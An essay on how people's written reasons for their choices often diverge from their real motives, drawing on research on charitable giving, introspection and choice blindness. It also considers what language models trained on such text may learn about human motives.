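# Self-justification in written accounts of motives, and what language models learn from it

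## What counts as a person's motive, and why written reasons are used to find it

Self-justification is the practice of giving reasons that make one's own actions look sensible or good. People do it in diaries, memoirs, press statements, court testimony and online posts, and usually think they are just explaining themselves. Historians, psychologists and ordinary readers use these written reasons to work out why people act as they do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text from enormous collections of human writing, and in effect they use these reasons in the same way.

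For example, a man stops at a colleague's desk and asks her to sponsor his run for a children's hospital. She gives £20 and writes on his fundraising page, "Every child deserves the best care."

Several things may have led her to give the £20. He asked her, he was standing there, she likes him, four people from the office had already put their names on the page, and she does care about sick children. In her comment she mentions only the last.

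The others matter too. *Generosity and philanthropy* (Bekkers and Wiepking, 2007), a review of research on giving, cites an American and a Dutch survey in which 85 and 86 percent of donations followed a request. This does not prove that requests cause giving, since charities send more of them to people who already give a lot. Small details of the request can also have an effect. *Worth 1000 Words* (2014) reports a workplace experiment in which employees received messages from a colleague who was already a donor. Sign-ups for workplace giving more than doubled when the message included the colleague's picture, but probably few of the new donors would give the picture as their reason.

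### Motives, stated reasons and justifications

A *motive* is a consideration or influence that helped cause an action, whether or not the person knows of it. The man's presence at the desk is a motive if the woman would have given less, or nothing, without it. A *stated reason* is the explanation a person gives, in speech or writing, for their own action. Here, it is the sentence in the comment box. The motive and the stated reason are often the same.

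The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an action, reasons the person acts on, and reasons that merely explain what the person did. Its example is a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, but the government may have acted partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A press release would presumably mention obesity whether or not the shares played a part. "Motive", in the sense above, covers both the considerations a person acts on and the influences that explain the act without the person having weighed them. It excludes reasons that would justify the act but did not influence anyone.

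Suppose the woman never thought of sick children until the comment box appeared. Her sentence is then a *post-hoc justification*, a stated reason that she came up with after the action and that did not help cause it. People who decline to help also give such justifications. They often say that the victims are not their responsibility, and Bekkers and Wiepking point out that this denial is sometimes a consequence of not helping rather than its cause.

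If she believes her sentence but it is false as an explanation, she is *confabulating*, which means sincerely giving a false explanation. Bortolotti (2017) argues in *Stranger than Fiction* that people who confabulate about everyday choices need not be wrong about their own attitudes. The woman may be right that she cares about sick children and wrong only in thinking that this is why she gave the £20. She also lacks the information that would correct her, so admitting ignorance is not an obvious option for her.

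Or perhaps she knows that she gave to avoid an awkward moment, but writes about children because the whole office reads the page. This is *impression management*, adjusting what you say or do to control how other people see you. It doesn't require lying, because someone with four true reasons can publish only the most attractive one. The gift itself can also be impression management, if she gave in order to look generous.

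Nobody can tell from the comment box which of these happened.

### From the act to the text

Information about what caused the gift is lost or changed at several points before a language model can learn from it. The causes include the request, the face at the desk, and the woman's sympathy. She notices some of these, certainly the request, but she may not realize that she would have ignored the same words in an email. What she says about the gift also depends on her audience. She tells her husband at dinner that she could hardly say no with the man standing there, but on the fundraising page she writes about children. The page stays online for years, while nobody writes down the dinner remark. A model later trained on a copy of the page gets her sentence about children but no information about the man at the desk.

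Research on motives has the same problem in a milder form, because people can only endorse the reasons listed in a questionnaire. In *The Development and Validation of the Motives to Donate Scale*, Konrath and Handy (2017) had American donors rate their agreement with possible reasons for giving, from 1 to 5. Altruism had the highest average, at 4.21. Social reasons, such as having friends who donate, averaged 3.15, and the wish to feel powerful, needed or recognised averaged 2.20. None of the 18 statements in the final scale concerns having been asked to give, so the answers could not show what part requests played in these people's donations.

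### How anyone can know that a stated reason is wrong

The woman gave her £20 once. Nobody, including her, saw what she would have done if the man had sent an email instead, so nobody can check her stated reason directly. A stated reason may name something that had no effect, or name something that had a little effect and leave out the main cause. Evidence of either error has to come from many people or many choices.

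A loose comparison between stated reasons and behaviour can suggest that the reasons are wrong. Konrath and Handy's donors rated tax benefits lowest of all, at 2.06. Yet Auten and colleagues' 2002 estimate, reported by Bekkers and Wiepking, is that each one percent rise in the after-tax cost of giving brings a lasting fall in giving of 0.79 to 1.26 percent. The donors may still have judged their own motives correctly, since their average age was about 28 and many may never have claimed a deduction. To show that a stated reason is wrong, researchers need to match the reason more closely to the behaviour, and they have three main yardsticks for doing so.

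The most direct way to test for a motive is to vary a factor at random and see whether behaviour changes. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2011) placed Salvation Army bell-ringers at the entrances of a supermarket near Boston over four days. During some periods the bell-ringers rang without speaking and avoided eye contact, and during others they looked at each passer-by and asked them to give. Asking raised giving by 45 to 69 percent. The schedule balanced the conditions across days and times of day, so the difference is good evidence that the spoken request caused donations. But it doesn't show why any particular donor gave. If 100 people give when the bell-ringer is silent and 145 give when asked, at least 45 of the 145 gave because somebody spoke to them, but we can't tell from the totals which ones. A donor who swore that the request had played no part might therefore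 be right.

Random variation also shows that a factor matters without showing why. Andreoni and colleagues think that a request stirs empathy. When only one door had a bell-ringer who spoke, nearly a third of the shoppers heading for it used another entrance, and on this explanation they were empathetic people limiting their exposure to requests. But the researchers concede that the results also fit another explanation, that people give because they dislike refusing. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) distinguishes people who like to give from people who would rather not give but dislike saying no. In its experiment, some households received a flyer warning that a fundraiser was coming. When the flyer let people tick a "do not disturb" box, giving fell by 30 percent. Either explanation would produce the same rise in donations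 at the supermarket, but they differ on whether a giver's stated reason is accurate. If requests work through empathy, "I felt for those families" may be a fair account of why someone gave when asked. If they work through the discomfort of refusing, it is a post-hoc justification.

Researchers often cannot assign the factor at random. People who receive a request from a friend, for example, probably share the friend's tastes and might have given anyway. Meer (2011), in *Brother, can you spare a dime?*, addressed this problem using a university's alumni records. He compared graduates whose first-year roommate later raised funds for the university with graduates whose roommate volunteered for it in some other way. He also compared the same graduate in years with and without a request from an acquaintance. Social ties still strongly affected whether people gave and how much. Such methods require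 an extra assumption, in this case that the two kinds of roommate differ in nothing else that affects giving.

Another way to check someone's stated reasons is to watch them make many choices and estimate how much each feature of the options counted. Suppose the woman chooses between two charities a hundred times, and the charities differ in cause, running costs and whether a colleague recommends them. If she nearly always picks the recommended one, the recommendation carries a large weight in her choices, whatever she writes afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this with homes and films that varied on nine attributes, and then asked people what weights they thought they had used. The two sets of weights agreed well, with average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). *Parental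 rights or parental wrongs* found weaker agreement among parents choosing schools, with an average correlation of 0.39 between the weights in their choices and their own ratings of importance.

This method covers only the features that the researcher thought to include, so it would leave out a man standing at the desk. It also needs dozens of similar choices, which makes it unsuitable for decisions people make only a few times, such as resigning, marrying or confessing. Finally, it depends on a correct model of how people turn weights into a choice. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 percent of their participants weighed every feature, and they criticise older studies for assuming that everyone does. Someone who looks at only one feature may describe this accurately, but a researcher who uses the wrong model will still count the description as wrong.

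Neither random variation nor fitted weights can distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie. To do that, researchers compare what people report when they have more to lose by being candid with what they report when they have less to lose. For example, researchers could ask a random half of the office's donors to explain their gift on a signed sheet that the organiser will read, and the other half to explain it on an anonymous slip. If the signed sheets mention compassion more often, the gap measures impression management. Konrath and Handy used a weaker substitute, a short test of how far people describe themselves in implausibly flattering terms ("I have never intensely disliked anyone"). High scorers reported more altruistic reasons for giving. But they may simply be nicer people, which the correlation can't rule out and random assignment to the sheet or the slip would.

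Candour comparisons miss confabulation, because a person who believes a false explanation will repeat it on an anonymous slip. The methods are therefore most useful together. Suppose a separate experiment found that the office gives far more when asked in person than by email. If donors write "I couldn't refuse" on the anonymous slips, they knew why they gave and were being polite on the signed sheets. If they still write about children and never mention the request, many of them probably did not know.

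### Why behaviour alone does not settle what people want

All this effort might seem unnecessary. Why not ignore what people say, and read their values off what they do? The trouble is that behaviour reflects both a person's goals and the way the person decides, mistakes included, and an observer sees only the combined result. Suppose the woman gives whenever someone asks her in person, and never otherwise. Here are two explanations:

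- She wants to help, and forgets about it until somebody asks.
- She wants to keep her money, and cannot bring herself to refuse.

Both accounts fit everything she does, but making more requests of her would do her a favour if the first is true and exploit a weakness if the second is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any goal is consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable decision process. Watching a person for longer does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

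Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably identify her motives, because Armstrong and Mindermann find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. In one useless explanation, the person wants nothing and just acts as she does. In another, she wants whatever she does and never makes a mistake. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which she wants the reverse and reliably chooses against her own wishes. They also argue that the sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones, though their argument for this is mostly qualitative.

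People can still judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour, such as that a man who walks into a glass door did not mean to. Anyone who wants to infer human values, whether an economist or an engineer building a machine to serve those values, needs similar assumptions or evidence beyond observed behaviour.

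Text is the most abundant source of evidence about motives. People have written down reasons for almost everything they do, along with judgements about which acts were mistakes. If true, "I meant to give and kept forgetting" would be enough to decide between the woman's two explanations. But writing such a comment is itself an act, shaped by the writer's own goals and errors, so using it as evidence requires assumptions about how honest and well informed such comments are. Armstrong and Mindermann caution against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality, since these change over history and with how the question is worded.

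### How a language model is trained

A language model starts with no knowledge of people. During training, a computer gives it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. The computer then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more likely. After many billions of repetitions, the model has picked up grammar, facts, styles and a good deal about what people tend to write in a given situation. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a *base model*.

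Suppose a language model's training text contains thousands of fundraising pages. To predict them well, the model has to give high probability to sentences about children and care after "I donated because", and low probability to "he was standing at my desk". Training doesn't check whether any donor's explanation was true. The model can still learn other explanations for giving from novels, psychology papers and anonymous forums.

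*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Typically, people first write examples of good answers for it to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Companies also use ratings from other models, and tasks with answers that a program can check, but questions about people's motives mostly have no such answers. If a user asks why the woman gave £20, the assistant might reply that she cares about sick children, or that she found it hard to refuse a colleague to his face. Raters can reward the reply they find more helpful, fair or plausible, but none of them knows why she gave.

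## How accurately people report the causes of their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They based this on a review of other people's experiments and several small ones of their own. On this view, someone who explains why she did something is mostly guessing, and her guess is about as good as a stranger's. So the woman who gave £20 may not know why she did it any better than a rater who never met her, although most people would assume she does.

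Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves. The woman knows that she felt sorry for the children, that a colleague was standing at her desk, and what she was paying attention to at the time. But in their view, she cannot observe any of these things causing her to give.

### The stocking experiment

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey. Interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

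Nisbett and Wilson made this finding by accident, while trying and failing to influence people through the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look along a row before choosing, and so favour what they see last.

As with the shoppers who passed the bell-ringers, the totals don't show which people would have chosen differently if the order had changed. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softest may also have been reporting a real impression. If it felt softest because she touched it last, position affected her choice through that impression. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right to think some other factor mattered more than the one under study, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a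 decision process with the process itself. The shopper might accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison.

That may be a valid defense of introspection, but it does not help anyone who reads her explanation to learn why she chose that pair, because the explanation leaves out the influence of position.

Some of the other evidence is closer to charitable giving. Latané and Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson review, found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. They asked their participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants always said no. Here too, the participants may have known the real reason but not wanted to admit that something so trivial had stopped them from helping.

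Embarrassment is less likely to explain the next result. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

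People also cite factors that had no effect. In another experiment, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

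These experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected errors. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Explanations as plausible guesses

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people can explain their behaviour fluently, even if they can't observe its causes, because they draw on causal theories, which are beliefs about what usually causes what. For example, a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party might say he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer by asking himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checking that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

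Many of these beliefs come from culture. Some are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light is about to change, while others are common assumptions, such as that flowers make people happy. People learn a few more from experience. When nothing else is available, they look for a cause that resembles the effect. The weave of a stocking seems a more plausible reason to prefer it than its place on a table. This habit would help explain why people can give reasons even for choices they never made.

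The theory implies that reports will often be right. If a stranger punches someone, the victim knows why he dislikes the stranger, because the cause is obvious and plausible. Errors should be common when the real cause is small, part of the background, or something that didn't happen. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours.

Sympathy is a plausible cause of a gift to a children's hospital, so the woman would name it whether or not it had moved her to give. A reader therefore cannot tell from her explanation whether sympathy was the cause.

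Nisbett and Wilson tested the theory by comparing people who made a judgement with outsiders who only guessed at it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then how much each factor had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file answered similar questions from one-line descriptions.

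The readers' reports about intelligence matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, but the observers did just as well, at 0.98. The readers' reports about the other ratings were very inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers were about equally inaccurate. Readers and observers agreed closely on all the ratings, which suggested that both groups were consulting the same beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that researchers should credit people with awareness only when their reports are more accurate than an observer's.

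*On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (Beauvois and Cambon, 1997) is a partial replication in which 96 business students read a similar file. Half were asked to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise the details. Reported and real effects correlated at only 0.25 among those forming an impression, compared with 0.97 among those memorising the details.

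Both groups gave much the same reports but made different judgements, so the memorisers' greater accuracy is not evidence of better insight. Beauvois and Cambon think that the memorisers had formed no impression while reading, so when they had to judge the applicant they worked from the common beliefs that they later cited as their reasons. That would explain why their reports were accurate. Written reasons may likewise be more reliable for decisions that people reach by working through a file than for decisions based on a first impression.

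### Why the argument stalled

In 1978 Smith and Miller replied that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. Nisbett and Wilson could take any inaccurate report as evidence against introspection and attribute any accurate one to a causal theory that happened to be right.

They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible for participants to observe. In the job-applicant experiment, the "effect" of the spilled coffee is the difference between the average ratings given by women who read about it and women who did not. Each woman read only one version of the file, so she could not have found that difference by examining her own thoughts, however well she knew them.

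The statistics were a further problem. Each correlation rests on five pairs of averages, one pair per factor, so a single unusual factor can change it a lot. Averages also hide differences between individuals. If the coffee charmed one reader and annoyed another, both could report this correctly and the average effect would still be zero. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the participants did have access to their own mental processes.

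Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they are attending to, for instance by thinking aloud as they solve a puzzle. When they are asked afterwards why they did something, the answer often depends on information they never attended to, so they infer it. This is a reasonable defence of verbal reports as a research tool, but a much weaker defence of diaries, memoirs and press statements, which nearly always answer a "why" question after the event.

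Ten years after the original paper, Peter White reviewed the debate and questioned whether psychologists had a clear enough idea of what a mental "process" is to test whether people have access to one. He also thought unambiguous tests would be hard to devise.

Comparing people's explanations of their choices with observers' explanations cannot settle whether people perceive the causes or guess them. Suppose the woman and a stranger both correctly say that she gave out of sympathy. She may have looked inward while the stranger guessed, so equal accuracy does not show that she was guessing too. If she is right more often than the stranger, that does not prove introspection either, because she has private facts to guess from. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who knows that he hates being slapped on the back by strangers. He can explain his irritation better than an observer can,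 without having perceived what caused it.

Accuracy is easier to measure than introspection, and it matters more to someone using written reasons as evidence. If the woman's explanation is right, how she arrived at it makes little difference.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues' comparison of fitted and reported weights is the best evidence that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic. The participants, American adults recruited online, each made 100 choices between two options, which were compared in a table on nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary rental homes that differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked.

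People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated each attribute on a 100-point scale, where the lowest rating meant they did not care about it at all and the highest meant it completely determined their choices.

The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute and had only to name it, which could have inflated the averages. Leaving out such participants lowers the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Knowing which attributes they had ignored doesn't fully explain the participants' scores either. When Morris and colleagues counted only the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. The film correlation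 is much weaker, and the film study was the only one in which the choices had any consequence.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The researchers described three shortcuts:

- deciding on one attribute alone
- giving equal weight to every attribute that matters
- noting which option is better on each attribute, and ignoring by how much

People could use these shortcuts alone, together or not at all, which makes six possible methods. Between 35 and 47 percent of participants correctly reported exactly which shortcuts they had used. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time, so people knew something about their method, but most got at least part of it wrong.

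Morris and colleagues also compared participants with observers, and did so much more fairly than the job-applicant experiment had. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one participant, clicked along with them, and then answered the same questions about that person. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not, but their average correlation was still lower, by 0.17 for homes (to roughly 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (to roughly 0.32). If people explained their choices only from beliefs that everyone shares, the observers should have matched them.

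Private facts could still explain the difference. Someone who remembers being miserable in a tiny flat can infer that size must have mattered to her. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled their participant in traits such as age and race were no more accurate about that person. The researchers think introspection is the most likely explanation but accept that they have not proved it.

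The results would have surprised most specialists. Before seeing them, 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for the home studies, and their mean guess was 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. The scientists' mean guess on choice method, 36 percent, was almost exactly right.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. Some participants described the causes of their choices almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. The researchers tested many possible predictors of accuracy, including reasoning ability and questionnaires on which people rate their own insight, but none was reliable. A memoirist's confidence in her self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence that she has it.

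These results do not refute the stocking experiment. The attributes were labelled, visible and sensible things to care about, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the influence of such attributes accurately, though no more accurately than observers could. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the options so that position could not distort the weights, but they did not ask whether anyone knew of its influence. They suggest that future experiments introduce subtle visual cues and test whether people can report the effects. For now it seems quite possible that someone can know how much she cared about the kitchen without knowing that she favours whatever is on the right.

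### Choosing a school

Parents compare schools on published scores, and the choice matters to them, whereas few people choose films by comparing nine scores in a table. In the all-parent experiment in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, 202 parents of high-school-aged children made 14 choices, each among three invented schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test scores. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

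These percentages correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 on average, somewhat higher than the 0.39 for the same parents' general ratings of importance. To estimate the highest correlation possible, the researchers simulated parents who applied their stated percentages perfectly. The correlation for the simulated parents was 0.77, well above that for the real ones. In 16 percent of the choices, the real parents' stated weights would have led to a different school from the fitted weights.

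The 0.54 for schools and the 0.80 for homes measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that people understand their choice of school less well. Morris and colleagues tested whether the attributes each person rated highest were the ones that weighed most in her choices. The school figure instead compares parents with one another on a single attribute at a time, and measures whether those who claimed to care more about it gave it more weight. Suppose every parent cares most about graduation rates and says so. Each parent then looks accurate on the first measure, but this adds nothing to the second, which picks up only differences between parents.

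There are other reasons for caution. Fourteen choices reveal less about a person than a hundred would. Because the simulated parents added up every attribute, 0.77 may be too high a standard for real parents who took shortcuts.

One of the seven attributes, the percentage of students from racial or ethnic minorities, was socially sensitive. The researchers could have used it to study whether parents understate how much race affects their choices, but they did not examine this. They report how closely stated and fitted weights agree, mostly as averages over all seven attributes. Even a large mismatch on the minority percentage would have been ambiguous, because a parent might not know that race had influenced her or might prefer not to say so.

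A later experiment in the series, with both parents and non-parents, may show the effect of a milder kind of embarrassment. Some participants also saw an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website. Depending on the version, the grade carried 12 to 17 percent of the weight in their choices, but they reported only 6 to 12 percent. They may have disliked admitting that they relied on someone else's judgment, or they may not have noticed. Part of the gap may also come from the method, because random error in the estimates tends to add weight to attributes that hardly mattered.

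### From rating scales to written reasons

In all the recent experiments, people rated items on a list, for example by scoring nine attributes out of 100. The list helped them remember what might have influenced them. Someone writing a diary has no such list and has to think of the possible causes herself.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an old experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier in which participants had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When participants were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord under persistent questioning.

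Prompting can also lead people to report false causes. Some of Maier's participants had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. In the detergent experiment, about a third of the students accepted that the memorised words had influenced them once the experimenters suggested it, but for some answers far more students claimed an influence than the words could have affected. An unprompted account avoids false suggestions of this kind, but it can leave out real causes that a question might have brought to mind.

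Morris and colleagues asked their participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen, before showing them any scales, but did not analyse those answers in the paper. Comparing the answers with the fitted weights would directly test how much a reader can learn from written reasons. Written reasons seem certain to lose some information even when the writer is honest and well informed. A tenant who weighed size, traffic and the kitchen might write only that she fell in love with the kitchen, which is true but gives a poor idea of how she chose.

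In a 2009 study by the sociologist Stephen Vaisey, American teenagers picked from a short list how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right, for example by doing what would make them happy or by following God or scripture. Their answers predicted their later conduct, but in interviews they often could not explain well, in their own words, how they made moral decisions. Prediction is weaker evidence than the fitted weights, because an answer can predict behaviour without naming its cause, and the question concerned a general outlook rather than any particular act. Still, the result suggests that people can recognise in a list something they would struggle to write down. If so, a vague or conventional written reason is poor evidence that the writer lacks self-knowledge. Good scores on a rating scale are also poor evidence that her written account will be accurate.

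Delay probably makes written accounts less accurate. The participants in these experiments reported on choices they had just made, whereas people write memoirs decades later. Nisbett and Wilson predicted, but did not test, that explanations become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was actually present and fill in what would usually be there. If they were right, a resignation letter should include more of the unusual, specific causes of leaving a job than a memoir chapter written in retirement, at least where the writer felt free to mention them.

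The experiments also dealt with choices whose reasons are unusually easy to admit, such as choosing a flat for its kitchen. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to social choices, in which people may prefer not to know about their own biases, or may know and keep quiet. For example, someone who gave £20 because she felt unable to refuse a colleague might prefer not to examine her motive too closely, even in private.

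## Reasons people give for choices they did not make

In the stocking experiment, the effect of position appeared only in the totals, so nobody could say which shoppers had given a wrong reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who gave wrong reasons. They asked people to choose between two options, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. In most cases, people answered as if they had chosen it.

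The researchers named this effect *choice blindness*. The term here means failing to report that someone has secretly swapped your choice, and often giving reasons for the option you did not choose. Researchers disagree about whether people who fail to report a swap noticed it.

### The card trick

The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it. In some trials, the experimenter swapped the faces using a copy of the other face hidden behind each photograph. He slid the hidden copy across, so the participant received the face they had not chosen, and covered the original with his sleeve.

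Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. Participants reported 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13 percent. The figure rises to at most 26 percent if it includes people who said in an interview afterwards that something had been wrong. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time reported more swaps, but no more than 27 percent at once, even when the two faces looked quite different.

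Some of the explanations must have been false. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman, for example, might say that he liked her dark hair. Others must have referred to the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph he was now holding. But many would fit almost anyone, so the swap doesn't prove them false. Someone who says she chose a face for its eyes may really have chosen the first face for that reason, even though she is now looking at the second.

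### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried a similar trick on 180 shoppers at a Swedish supermarket. Their jars opened at both ends and held a different jam or tea in each, which let the researchers swap the samples. Shoppers compared two samples, tried their favourite again, and explained why they preferred it. They objected at once to about 14 percent of the swaps. Including shoppers who said later that they had noticed, and those who merely remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time, raised the total to 33 percent for jam and 32 percent for tea. Shoppers missed at least half of the swaps even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

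Half of the shoppers knew they would take home whatever they chose, which should have made them more careful. Knowing this made no difference to how many jam swaps they detected, and they detected fewer tea swaps than the other shoppers (20 percent against 46 percent).

People also miss changes to their answers on moral questions, which they may care about more than jam. In a 2012 survey, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people how strongly they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements, left the ratings as they were, and asked people to explain their answers. Participants objected immediately to about a third of the reversals when the statements were general moral principles, and to nearly half when they concerned current issues. Still, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement. Even when people had chosen a rating at the very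 end of the scale, they accepted 31 percent of the reversals. In 2026, researchers also swapped the choices of people who rate AI models' answers.

### Comparing real and false explanations word by word

A reader who has only the words does not know which explanations follow a swap. Johansson, Hall and colleagues therefore looked for anything in the wording that would identify the false ones in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). In the 2005 experiment, three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap had already scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores had not differed between explanations that followed a swap and those that did not.

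For the new analysis, 80 people again chose between faces. After leaving out the swaps that people had detected and a few failed recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. About half were short, averaging 20 words. For the rest, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked what else the participant had thought of, and these averaged 97 words.

The researchers first counted words and other features of speech. They expected people explaining a swapped choice to hedge more ("I think", "perhaps"), pause more, laugh nervously, give fewer details and use simpler language. Earlier research had also found that liars say "I" less often. In the short explanations, none of these signs distinguished swapped choices from real ones. In the long explanations, two measures differed. Nouns made up 8.9 percent of the words about real choices and 7.8 percent of the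 words about swapped ones. Positive adjectives made up 4.7 percent for real choices and 3.7 percent for swapped ones.

The researchers made about fifty comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three differences as strong as these two. Still, it would make sense for people to speak more warmly about a face they had actually preferred. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, but those were all short, so this is weak evidence against the differences.

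The second method, *latent semantic analysis*, compares meanings instead of counting particular kinds of words. It relies on the fact that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar company. It worked like this:

1. A computer went through a million words of ordinary Swedish text and recorded which words occurred within 15 words of each other.
2. It compressed this record into 150 numbers for each word. These numbers work like coordinates on a map, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together.
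3. The researchers averaged the coordinates of the words in each explanation, which gave one point per explanation.
4. They measured the distance between the average point for real choices and the average point for swapped ones.
5. They shuffled the explanations between the two groups at random, 200 times, and measured the distance each time.

If people talked about different things after a swap, the true distance should be clearly larger than the shuffled distances. This method, like the word counts, showed no reliable difference.

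Both methods easily distinguished men's explanations from women's, and the word counts alone showed more than twenty significant differences between the sexes. The methods' failure to distinguish explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones is therefore some evidence that the two are similar, though they may have missed a difference much smaller than the one between men and women.

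The result also comes from only a few hundred remarks about strangers' faces. People have few things to say about a face, so they might say "nice eyes" whether they are remembering a reason or inventing one. Latent semantic analysis also ignores word order, so a modern language model, which takes it into account, might find cues that the 2006 methods missed. I don't expect these cues to be strong, however. Software of that period that used wording alone to detect deliberate lies was right only 60 to 65 percent of the time, and people who confabulate are not trying to deceive anyone.

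Johansson and colleagues treat the claim that people also make up reasons for their real choices as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The explanations would also sound alike if people accurately reported their reasons for real choices and made plausible guesses about the swapped ones. The experiments with homes and films, where people knew fairly well what had mattered to them, support this alternative, at least for choices of that kind.

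The wording of a reason may not reveal whether it is genuine. A language model trained on the 391 transcripts would learn from the false explanations as well as the genuine ones, unless something else in the text, such as a note about the swap, distinguished them. Diaries and press statements rarely include such a note.

### Do people notice and keep quiet?

In a commentary published with the 2006 analysis, Moore and Haggard suggested that some participants might suspect a swap but not want to tell the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues replied that many participants were astonished when they learned about the trick. In the 2005 experiment, they had also asked people who reported no swaps whether they would have noticed one, and 84 percent said yes, which would be an odd answer from someone who had noticed a swap and kept quiet.

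*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tests the suspicion more directly, in two computer experiments with 64 participants in total. In the first, 41 people guessed which of two colour photographs had the higher rating in a competition. Eight times, the researchers then showed them the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants pointed out 56 percent of these swaps as they happened. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. Participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not pointed out earlier, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped.

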